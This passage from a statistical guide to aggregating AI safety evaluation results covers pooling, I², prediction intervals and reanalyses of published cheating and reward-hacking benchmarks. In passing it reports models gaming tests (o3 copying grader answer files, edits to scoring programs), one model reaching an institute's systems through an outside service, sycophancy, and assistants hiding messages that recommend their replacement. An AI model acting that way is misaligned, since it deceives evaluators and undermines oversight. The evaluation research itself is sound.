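$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_k}\,d_k + \frac{v_k}{\tau^2 + v_k}\,\hat\mu$$

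We can approximate this for A and B with the random-effects values, a $\tau^2$ of 31 and a mean of +2.3:

| Task | Items | Observed A − B (points) | After partial pooling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 800 | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| Coding | 150 | +4.0 | +3.6 |
| Browser | 50 | +12.0 | +6.2 |

The chat gap hardly changes, because 800 items measure it well, while the browser gap shrinks by half. A is still better on chat and worse on the other two tasks. A full Bayesian analysis would also account for the uncertainty in $\tau^2$, which would depend heavily on the prior with only three tasks.

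For a choice between two models, this gives a more cautious estimate for each small task, which helps when agent runs are expensive and a task may have fewer than 20 of them. It also gives a probability that a decision-maker can use directly. With the values above, there is about a 27% chance that A is safer on the average task of this kind. Luettgau and colleagues make a similar case for safety thresholds. If the limit is 25%, observed rates of 24.9% and 25.1% should lead to nearly the same decision, which is clear when the results are reported as probabilities of being over the limit.

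The HiBayES paper compares its method mainly with t-tests on averaged data, which are not the strongest alternative. A tester with hundreds of items per task, one level of grouping and many groups would probably lose little by using Miller's clustered standard errors, which are much easier to compute and explain. The Bayesian method is worth the effort when data are scarce and grouped at several levels.

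Partial pooling can understate a real safety weakness. Reducing the browser gap from 12 points to 6.2 is sensible if browser jobs are one more task of the same kind. But if they are the only jobs in which a model can make payments or delete files, there is little reason to expect the result to resemble chat, and the adjustment could remove about half of a real gap. The evaluator can add a variable to the statistical model for whether a task involves such actions, or collect more data. With 800 browser items and the same failure rates, partial pooling would leave the gap at almost 12 points.

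## Reporting how much results differ between tasks

Even a well-chosen average can give the wrong impression of a model, because it doesn't show how much the results vary from task to task. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on one METR task set and about 30% on another. Weighting the two sets equally gives an average of about 15%, which is far from the rate on either set.

The simplest remedy is to publish the task results beside the average. Miller recommends giving the number of questions and a standard error with every score. For A and B, the table could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

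| Task | Runs per model | A's failures | B's failures | A − B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 800 | 8: 1.0% (0.5 to 2.0) | 32: 4.0% (2.8 to 5.6) | −3.0 (−4.5 to −1.5) |
| Coding | 150 | 15: 10.0% (6.2 to 15.8) | 9: 6.0% (3.2 to 11.0) | +4.0 (−2.1 to +10.1) |
| Browser | 50 | 10: 20.0% (11.2 to 33.0) | 4: 8.0% (3.2 to 18.8) | +12.0 (−1.4 to +25.4) |

The counts matter because a failure rate of 20% could come from 10 failures in 50 runs or from 1 in 5. They also let readers apply their own weights to the tasks. The confidence intervals use Wilson's method, which is more accurate than adding and subtracting two standard errors when there are few failures.

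If the report also gives an average, readers need to know the weights behind it and the weights at which the two models' averages would be equal. For A and B, that happens when chat gets two-thirds of the weight and coding and browser jobs are weighted 3 to 1.

### Reading a forest plot

A *forest plot* graphs the last column of that table. Each row is a task. A square marks the observed difference, and a horizontal line through the square shows its confidence interval. A vertical line marks zero, where the models tie. Deeks and colleagues explain that the area of each square represents the task's weight in the average, which draws attention to the tasks that affect the average most. A diamond at the bottom marks the average.

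In this text version for A and B, the squares are all the same size, and there are two averages at the bottom instead of one:

```
               A safer | B safer
Chat               -■- |
Coding               --|---■------
Browser               -|-----------■-------------
80/15/5 average     --◆|
Equal average         -|---◆-----
                 -5    0    5   10   15   20   25
                 Difference in failure rate (points)
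```

The chat square is to the left of zero and the other two are to the right, so the tasks favour different models. The two diamonds are also on opposite sides of zero, which shows the reversal. The browser line is long because 50 items give only an imprecise estimate.

Only the chat interval excludes zero. This doesn't show that the models are equally safe on the other two tasks, or that the difference between the models is the same on every task. Checking the latter requires comparing the tasks directly. The precision-weighted average difference for coding and browser jobs is +5.4 points (−0.2 to +10.9), which is 8.4 points above the chat difference (interval 2.6 to 14.2). This is good evidence that A does worse relative to B on agent work than on chat. The evidence that A fails more often than B on agent work is weaker, because the interval for that difference includes zero.

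### Why I² is not a measure of spread

Reviewers often sum up the disagreement between rows with a statistic called *I²*. It estimates how much of the variation in the observed differences comes from real differences between tasks, as opposed to chance:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(K-1)}{Q}$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks and $Q$ is the usual statistic for testing whether the true difference is the same on every task. Negative values of I² are set to zero. For A and B, $Q$ is 9.2, so I² is 7.2 / 9.2, or 78%.

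As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues call an I² of 75% or more "considerable" heterogeneity, but they warn that such thresholds can mislead. I² is a proportion, so it depends on the amount of chance variation as well as on how much the tasks really differ. Suppose A beats a third model by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 points on three tasks, and the tester has run so many items that each standard error is only 0.05 points. $Q$ is then 32 and I² is 94%, which is higher than the figure for A and B even though A's lead over the third model is nearly the same on every task.

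More data also raises I² when the spread between tasks stays the same. If the tester had run ten times as many items and seen the same failure rates, I² for A and B would have been 98%, but the differences would still have been −3, +4 and +12. Chat runs are cheap, so safety tests can be large, and large tests will often have a high I² even when the variation is too small to matter.

*Basics of meta-analysis* (2017) points out that an I² of 50% could mean effects range from 40 to 60 or from 10 to 90, and recommends reporting the range itself. With three tasks, I² is also very uncertain, because the interval for the between-task variance $\tau^2$ corresponds to an I² anywhere from 17% to nearly 100%.

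The standard deviation of the true differences, 5.6 points for A and B, is more useful because it has the same unit as the differences. But results can vary between tasks when measured in points and not when measured as ratios. If one model's failure rates on three tasks were 2%, 10% and 40%, and another model failed half as often on each, the differences would be 1, 5 and 20 points while the ratio stayed the same. An evaluator who finds a large spread in points should therefore check whether it disappears in ratios. For A and B it doesn't, because A has the lower rate on one task and the higher rate on the other two, so the ratio also varies.

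### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval for an average can be narrow even when the tasks differ enormously, because with enough tasks an evaluator can locate the average precisely. Someone about to use the models for a new kind of job needs a *prediction interval*, a range expected to hold the true difference on a new task of the same kind. Deeks and colleagues give a simple formula:

$$M \pm t_{K-1}\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE(M)^2}$$

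$M$ is the random-effects average and $SE(M)$ is its standard error. The multiplier $t_{K-1}$ comes from the t-distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. It is larger when there are fewer tasks, because $\tau^2$ is then estimated less precisely. For A and B, $M$ is +2.3, $\tau^2$ is 31 and $SE(M)$ is 3.8, so $\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE(M)^2}$ is 6.7. With three tasks the multiplier is 4.30, and the interval runs from −26.7 to +31.3 points.

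On a fourth task, A could fail anywhere from 27 percentage points less often than B to 31 points more often. Neither model failed more than 20% of the time on any task in the test, so this range includes almost any difference that anyone would have expected.

The prediction interval depends heavily on the degrees of freedom. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter used $K-2$ when they introduced the interval in 2009, while the Cochrane handbook now uses $K-1$. Cochrane's software takes its multiplier from the normal distribution if the reviewer chooses the ordinary confidence interval for the average.

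| Multiplier | Value with three tasks | Prediction interval for A − B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 1.96 | −10.9 to +15.5 |
| t, $K-1$ degrees of freedom | 4.30 | −26.7 to +31.3 |
| t, $K-2$ degrees of freedom | 12.71 | −83 to +88 |

Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more and the small studies don't give systematically different results from the large ones. The comparison of A and B meets neither condition. Comparisons will often fail the second condition when two averages rank the models differently, because with equal runs for both models, such a reversal requires the differences between them to vary with task size.

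Recent research has concentrated on prediction intervals based on few studies. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) warns that 95% intervals from the usual formulas can contain the new result much less than 95% of the time, mainly because the formulas rely on a single uncertain estimate of $\tau^2$. Its alternative simulates the new study's effect while allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates. Kronthaler and Held (2025) take a related approach in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, and in their simulations the 95% intervals typically reached their stated coverage with more than three studies. So better methods than the simple formula exist for four or five tasks, but three tasks are still too few.

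More tasks would narrow the interval, up to a point. If the spread stayed at 5.6 points and the new tasks were about as large as the old ones, the formula with $K-1$ would give:

| Tasks | Margin either side of the average (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 13.5 |
| 25 | 11.8 |
| Unlimited | 10.9 |

With an average of +2.3, each model would still have a real chance of being safer on the next task, even after testing on an unlimited number of tasks. The interval would then be wide because the models have different strengths, rather than because of a lack of data.

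### Small tasks and worst tasks

A task with no failures needs an interval too. The highest failure rate $p$ that would still produce a clean record in $n$ independent runs one time in twenty is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is about $3/n$, a result called the *rule of three*. After 50 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 6%. (The two-sided intervals in the table for A and B are slightly more cautious and would reach 7%.)

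The rule holds only if the runs are independent. Gray Swan, for example, repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If a model always behaved the same way on a given variant, 50 clean runs would count as only ten independent observations, and the limit would be 26%.

It's also easy to apply the rule of three to the wrong rate. Suppose a model has no failures on any of 20 tasks with 50 runs each. The upper limit for its pooled failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But a model that failed 6% of the time on one task and never on the others would also have a pooled rate of 0.3%, so the developer can't claim that the failure rate on every task is below 0.3%.

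The opposite mistake is to treat the highest observed failure rate as the model's true rate on that task. Chance tends to inflate the highest rate, and the effect grows with the number of tasks. If a model's true failure rate is 5% on every task and the tester makes 50 runs on each, the highest observed rate will average about 9% with five tasks and 12% with 25. A model can therefore look worse just because it was tested on more tasks, so the highest rates are comparable only between models tested on the same tasks with the same number of runs on each.

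Partial pooling, also called *shrinkage*, corrects for this. In the example with 25 tasks, it would usually bring the 12% most of the way back to 5%, the correct value.

But the same correction can hide a real outlier. Suppose a model fails 1 of 50 runs on each of 24 tasks and 10 of 50 on the last. If the true rate on the last task were the overall rate of 2.7%, the chance of ten or more failures would be about one in a million. Yet the DerSimonian–Laird method estimates that the tasks don't differ at all, and it shrinks the last task's rate from 20% to 2.1%. This happens because the method calculates that task's sampling variance from its own high rate, which makes the result look very noisy, and then spreads the one discrepancy over 25 tasks. Using the overall rate to calculate the sampling variance raises the shrunken estimate to 13%, which is still well below 20%.

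An evaluator should print the raw counts next to any shrunken estimate. The best way to check a task with a suspiciously high failure rate is to write new items for it and run them. The rate will probably fall if it was high by luck, and stay high otherwise. The evaluator should estimate the rate from the new items alone, because the task was chosen for its high rate on the old ones.

### Opposite effects behind a small average

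Averaging over models can hide as much variation as averaging over tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, the software that organises a model's work. The study analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses it collected.

One scaffold, called map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts and answer each part separately, then combine the results. One benchmark measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Gringras dropped one model from this benchmark because the provider had served a different version. For the other five, these are the shares of answers that resisted the user's view:

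| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| **All five** | 33.8% | 34.2% | **+0.4** |

Map-reduce removed a third of Opus 4.6's resistant answers and nearly tripled Llama 4's. Each model answered about 500 questions in each setting, so changes this large aren't chance. A developer who read only the last row would miss them and conclude that map-reduce makes no difference to sycophancy. If we treat the models as the studies in a meta-analysis, the prediction interval for a sixth model is roughly −38 to +39 points, so a developer would have to test their own model.

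Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions the models wrote. Opus 4.6 repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of them, and resisted the user's view in 19% of those cases, compared with 46% of the rest. Llama 4 repeated such details about half as often. Gringras treats this analysis as exploratory, because each question's group depended on what the model wrote.

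The effect of map-reduce also varied between benchmarks. It lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points, but this average includes a fall of about 19 points on a test of truthfulness and a rise of 8.4 points on a test of whether models refuse the right requests. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single composite score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The composite could therefore be anywhere from useless to very reliable, and Gringras concludes that it can't support a decision about release.

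### The same average from different items

An average can also hide variation within a task. Keller and colleagues found the same average of about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but results varied more between questions on one task and more within individual questions on the other.

The two kinds of variation add up to a fixed total. If item $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the mean over $n$ items is $\bar p$, then

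$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within items}}$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation between items data noise and variation within items prediction noise. With a failure rate of 17%, the total variance is 0.141. One model with this rate might always fail the same 17 items in 100 and never fail the rest, so all the variance is data noise. Another might fail every item 17% of the time, so all of it is prediction noise. Someone who sends the same harmful request five times has a 17% chance of getting at least one failure from the first model and a 61% chance from the second.

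A tester can separate within-item variance from between-item variance by running each item twice. Half the share of items on which the two runs disagree estimates the within-item variance. If the runs disagree on 10% of items, that estimate is 0.05, which leaves 0.09 of the total 0.14 as variance between items. A and B ran each item only once, so their variance can't be split this way.

If most of the variation is between items, the tester needs new items rather than more runs. The tester also can't rely on human judgments of difficulty to predict which items models will fail. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Keller and colleagues found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models.

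### When to refuse a single number

Deeks and colleagues advise that an average may mislead when results vary considerably, particularly when they go in different directions. But a few tasks with the opposite sign don't rule out an average. If one model were truly 1 point safer on each of 25 tasks, and each difference had a standard error of 1 point, about four tasks would favour the other model by chance. An evaluator should check whether the tasks disagree more than chance would explain and whether plausible weights would change the order, both of which are true for A and B.

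If a report gives no overall number, readers who have to choose a model will make their own average, perhaps by adding up the failures. It's usually better to withhold only the general ranking and say which model looks safer under stated conditions. A company that knows its mix of tasks in deployment can compare models using a single standardised rate for ordinary failures, even if the ranking differs between tasks. The report should still give a separate result for any task on which one failure could be disastrous.

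For A and B, a short report could read:

Models A and B each attempted the same 1,000 items once. A failed 8 of 800 chat requests, 15 of 150 coding assignments and 10 of 50 browser jobs. B failed 32, 9 and 4, respectively. When the three tasks are weighted 80%, 15% and 5%, A fails 1.2 percentage points less often than B (95% interval: 2.9 less to 0.5 more). When they are weighted equally, A fails 4.3 points more often (95% interval: 0.6 less to 9.3 more). If coding assignments remain three times as common as browser jobs, A has the lower overall rate when chat exceeds two-thirds of use (95% interval for this threshold: 10% to 84%). On browser jobs, the true failure rate could be as high as 33% for A and 19% for B. These results do not support an overall ranking, and three tasks are too few to predict results on a fourth.

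## Checking a published safety ranking

Most published rankings give one figure per model and leave readers to work out how the tester calculated it. Anyone who wants to rely on such a ranking can ask six questions:

1. What counts as a failure, and what is the rate a share of: runs, messages, successful runs, or requests that failed at least once?
2. Which tasks does the test cover?
3. How many runs did each model make on each task?
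4. Did all the models face the same mix of tasks under the same instructions, and did the tester look equally hard for failures by each of them?
5. Which average produced the ranking?
6. Do the published results for each task allow another average?

Taking the questions in this order saves work, because if two rates are shares of different things, no later answer can make them comparable. The exception is question 6, which can make question 5 almost irrelevant. If one model has the lower rate on every task, it stays ahead under any weights that both models share, and the weights affect only the size of its lead.

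AISI's cheating test and Gray Swan's tracker are two current cases. Three other tests from 2026 also publish many details of their scoring. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long computer tasks with tempting shortcuts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want.

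| Test | What the rate is a share of | Tasks | Average | Results by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs with a cheating attempt | Hacking exercises, number not stated | Pooled | Not published |
| Gray Swan, cheating | Runs in which the agent cheated | 25 scenarios | Task-averaged | By environment |
| Gray Swan, Arena | Messages sent by attackers | 19 challenges | Pooled | By challenge |
| Kouremetis | Runs, or successful runs | 23 | Same either way for runs | Not needed for runs |
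| Thaman | Steps and chains of steps with an exploit | 4 families | Unclear | Rates, no counts |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Runs, or a difference between two conditions | 8 settings | Average over settings, weights not stated | Charts only |

### AISI's cheating rates

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, is accurate but gives little information about how the models compare, because a model counts as having cheated if it did so even once. A model that cheats in only 1% of runs has a 99% chance of cheating at least once over AISI's 475 runs per model.

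The rates are more informative. AISI charts a pooled rate for each model, the percentage of runs in which it attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate is 14.1%, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 17.5% if the runs are independent. Another model's rate would have to differ by about 4.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Repeated runs of the same exercise are not fully independent, so they would make the real uncertainty larger.

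AISI doesn't state how many exercises the runs covered or whether every model attempted the same ones. Since 475 is 5 × 95, AISI could have run 95 exercises five times each, and the pooled rate would then equal the average over exercises. It can't have run every exercise ten times, because 475 isn't a multiple of 10. But it may have run some exercises more often than others, and models with equal totals can still have different mixes of exercises. Models C and D had 1,000 runs each, and the pooled rate still ranked the wrong one first.

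AISI once misconfigured an evaluation, making it impossible to solve. The model under test tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems. If a model cheated in all five of its runs on an exercise like this, that one exercise would raise its overall rate by about a point. AISI doesn't state whether the ranking includes this evaluation.

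Question 4 also applies to AISI's monitor, which relies partly on the tested model's reasoning. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have missed more of their cheating than of other models' cheating. The effect could be small, because AISI defines cheating by what a model does, and the other models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning. Still, AISI's rates are all lower bounds, and some may be further below the true rate than others.

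### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 models. These are some of them, including several that Faisal reports:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
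| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each published rate gives 25 scenarios equal weight, so it would match the pooled rate if every scenario had the same number of variants, but could differ if the numbers vary. The published rates help narrow down the number of variants. If every scenario had one variant, run five times, each model would have 125 runs and its rate would have to be a multiple of 0.8%. That allows Astra's 0.8% but not Sol's 1.1%. The same check on the rates in the table rules out any equal number of variants from one to seven. So either every scenario has the same number of variants, at least eight, which means 1,000 or more runs per model, or the scenarios have different numbers of variants (or some runs are missing).

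Another reasonable average would give equal weight to each of the 11 environments that contain the 25 scenarios. Since 25 isn't a multiple of 11, some environments must contain more scenarios than others. If a scenario is the only one in its environment, its weight would rise from 4% to about 9%.

Even without the results for each environment, a reader can work out how far this change could move each model's average. Astra's 25 scenario rates add up to 25 × 0.8 = 20 percentage points. Its new average would be highest if all 20 points came from one scenario that was alone in its environment, which would give 20 / 11 = 1.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates add up to 1,570 points, and its new average would be lowest if as many of those points as possible were in one large environment. That environment could hold at most 15 scenarios, because the other ten environments need at least one each. Flash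 would then average 100% there, 70% in one other environment and 0% in the rest, for an overall rate of 170 / 11 = 15.5%. Astra's average therefore stays below Flash's however the scenarios are divided among the environments.

By the same reasoning, Astra stays ahead of every model with a published rate above about 13%. The order of models with closer rates isn't guaranteed. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Neon by 3.9 points, or a total of 97.5 points across 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which Neon nearly always cheats and Opus 5.5 never does would produce the whole lead. Chance matters too, since the interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so a reader choosing between these two models can check whether one scenario explains the lead.

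A buyer might also want to combine the tracker's separate benchmarks. On safeguards against chemical misuse, the failure rates are 1.4% for Astra, 2.3% for Sol and 5.7% for Neon. On biological misuse, they are 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The three models are in the same order on both benchmarks as on cheating, so no weighting of these three results would change that order. But Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models don't have the same lead. If an overall score included this benchmark, the ranking could therefore depend on how much weight the benchmark was given.

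The prompt injection results also show why the unit comes first on the list. Faisal writes that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts", but 14 successes in 15 attempts would be 93.3%, so the figure is probably an any-of-15 rate, meaning the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. In the Arena's November 2026 challenge, people broke the same model's safeguards in 11.4% of attempts. The two rates come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't show that one kind of attack works eight times as well as the other.

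Another weakness of the Arena's rates is that the attackers help decide the mix of attempts each model faces. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model's safeguards, so a model's rate per attempt depends partly on who attacked it and how long they kept trying. Gray Swan hides the models' names during the competitions, which stops people from choosing a target by reputation, but they can still give up sooner on a model that resists.

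### Share of runs or share of successes

Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks with three versions of the instructions and collected 1,518 records. Since 22 × 23 × 3 is 1,518, each model must have attempted each task once under each version. With equal counts, the pooled and task-averaged rates are identical for any failure counted per run, so question 5 needs no further work.

The cheating rate depends on the denominator. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. These percentages are consistent with 506 runs and 210 passes, 132 of them honest. The other 78 passes, obtained by cheating, are 15.4% of all runs but 37.1% of passes, and Kouremetis leads with the 37.1%. A third figure, a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%, is probably the share of runs with any cheating, successful or not.

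Measuring cheating as a share of passes rather than a share of runs can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model passes 20 of the 23 tasks, six of them by cheating, and another passes eight, four of them by cheating. Cheating accounts for 30% of the more capable model's passes and 50% of the weaker model's. But the more capable model cheated on 26% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 17% for the weaker one. The share of passes is useful for deciding how far to trust a capability score, while someone about to give an agent a list of jobs needs the share of runs.

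Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with earlier audits of a hacking benchmark called Cybench, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Only the 3.4% has a comparable denominator. The 0.3% should be compared with a share of all runs, such as the 15.4% or the 33.0%. The increase is more than tenfold on either basis, though the earlier audits covered different models and may have been less thorough.

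### Recomputing the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman tested models on four families of tasks: data pipelines, searches through server logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. The study counts six kinds of shortcut as exploits, such as editing the scoring program or copying answers from files meant for the grader. In one log search, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers and copied them in two steps instead of the roughly eight that the honest route took.

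The table gives Thaman's exploit rates in percent, along with the plain mean of the four families, which is the task-averaged rate:

| Model | Published overall | Data | Rebuild | Logs | Speed | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
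| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.38 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 6.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 6.75 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 8.00 |
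| o3 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 11.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 13.85 |

None of the 78 pairs of models changes order. The rate in every column rises or stays the same going down the table, so using the same weights for all the models could create a tie but could not reverse a pair. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 differ only on data pipelines, so they would tie if that family had no weight.

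Thaman also gives exploit rates for harder versions of the tasks, which have more data, more decoys and tighter limits. The overall rates above cover only the standard versions. When the two versions are combined, one pair can reverse:

| Model | Standard | Hard | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | **0.6%** | 3.9% | 2.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | **3.6%** | **2.20%** |

DeepSeek-V3 is 0.2 points better on standard tasks and 0.3 points worse on hard ones, so it looks safer than the other model only when standard tasks make up more than 60% of the mix. This reversal is not good evidence of a difference between the models, because DeepSeek-V3's 95% interval on standard tasks runs from 0.1% to 2.6%. Of the other 77 pairs, 75 keep their order whatever the mix, and two are tied on standard tasks but differ on hard ones. In one of the tied pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude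 Opus 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks, but Sonnet exploited 1.8% of the hard ones and Opus 1.2%.

The first table has no pooled rates because the number of runs that Thaman describes doesn't fit the published figures. Each model attempted ten instances per family with six steps in each, or about 60 steps per family. The lowest possible nonzero rate is therefore about 1.7%, so a rate of 0.4% is impossible. With equal numbers of instances, the overall rate should also equal the mean of the four family rates, but o3's overall rate is 11.8% and its mean is 11.35%. The overall rates must therefore use other weights or include other runs, such as the chains in which a model completes several steps in a row.

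The order of the models is also surprisingly consistent across families. o1 and o3-mini are only 0.3 to 0.5 points apart in each family, while the standard error of a rate based on 60 steps would be about 3 points. With so many models this close, chance should have changed the order in at least one family. The figures may come from more runs than Thaman describes, or from smoothing. Either way, the broad groups are more reliable than the order within them, and Thaman also advises trusting small differences less.

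### A suite that has no pooled rate

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest average rate in Grok 4 and the lowest in two Claude models. They chart the rates for each setting but don't include a table of counts, so a reader can't calculate exactly which pairs of models would change order if the settings were weighted differently.

Two of the eight settings couldn't be included in a pooled rate even with the counts. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work. The score is how much more often the agent leaves out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones, with negative values set to zero. In the other, the score compares how often an email assistant hides a message recommending a replacement for the assistant with how often it hides one about a different product. Both scores compare two rates instead of dividing failures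 by runs, so the eight settings can only be combined by averaging their scores.

Setting negative values to zero also pushes these scores up. Suppose an agent leaves out the link 20% of the time whatever the customer's mood. If the tester ran 100 conversations of each kind, the agent would still score about 2% on average, because only positive chance differences count.

The list of settings affects the weights too. Easy and hard programming problems from the same source count as two settings, as do two kinds of multiple-choice question. With equal weights, the programming problems get 25% of the total, but merging each pair into one setting would reduce this to 17%. Giving coding more weight would make training models to reason by reinforcement learning look worse, because that training raised the rate of gaming by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

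### How stable safety rankings are

A ranking can also change when the tester uses different prompts or a different judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They separated each of five benchmarks of harmful requests into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model, its instructions and its threshold). They then tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers, so differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in the answers.

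One scorer marked 97% of responses to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe. On the same prompts, the other four marked between 12% and 45%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the extreme scorer out of the rankings because it hardly distinguished between models.

In the remaining combinations, the models at the ends of the ranking mostly stayed there. Gemma-2, the safest, was always in the top three of the 13, and two models deliberately modified not to refuse requests were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One model adapted for finance moved across nine positions, and two others adapted for medicine and finance moved across six.

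Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. The evidence for this difference is modest, since it held for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05).

This study varies the scorer and the prompts but not the task weights, so it is only indirect evidence about the choice between averages. A ranking could stay the same under every scorer and still reverse if browser jobs get more weight. Swapping prompt sets comes closest to changing the weights, because each set has its own mix of harms, but it also changes the wording and difficulty of the requests.

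Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results for separate kinds of harm are more relevant to weighting. Different benchmarks ranked the models very similarly for fraud, with a mean correlation of 0.84. The correlation was only 0.29 for privacy, and below 0.4 for political campaigning and for hate, harassment and violence. Giving fraud more weight should therefore move a ranking in much the same direction whichever benchmark the evaluator uses, while the effect of giving privacy more weight would depend heavily on the benchmark.
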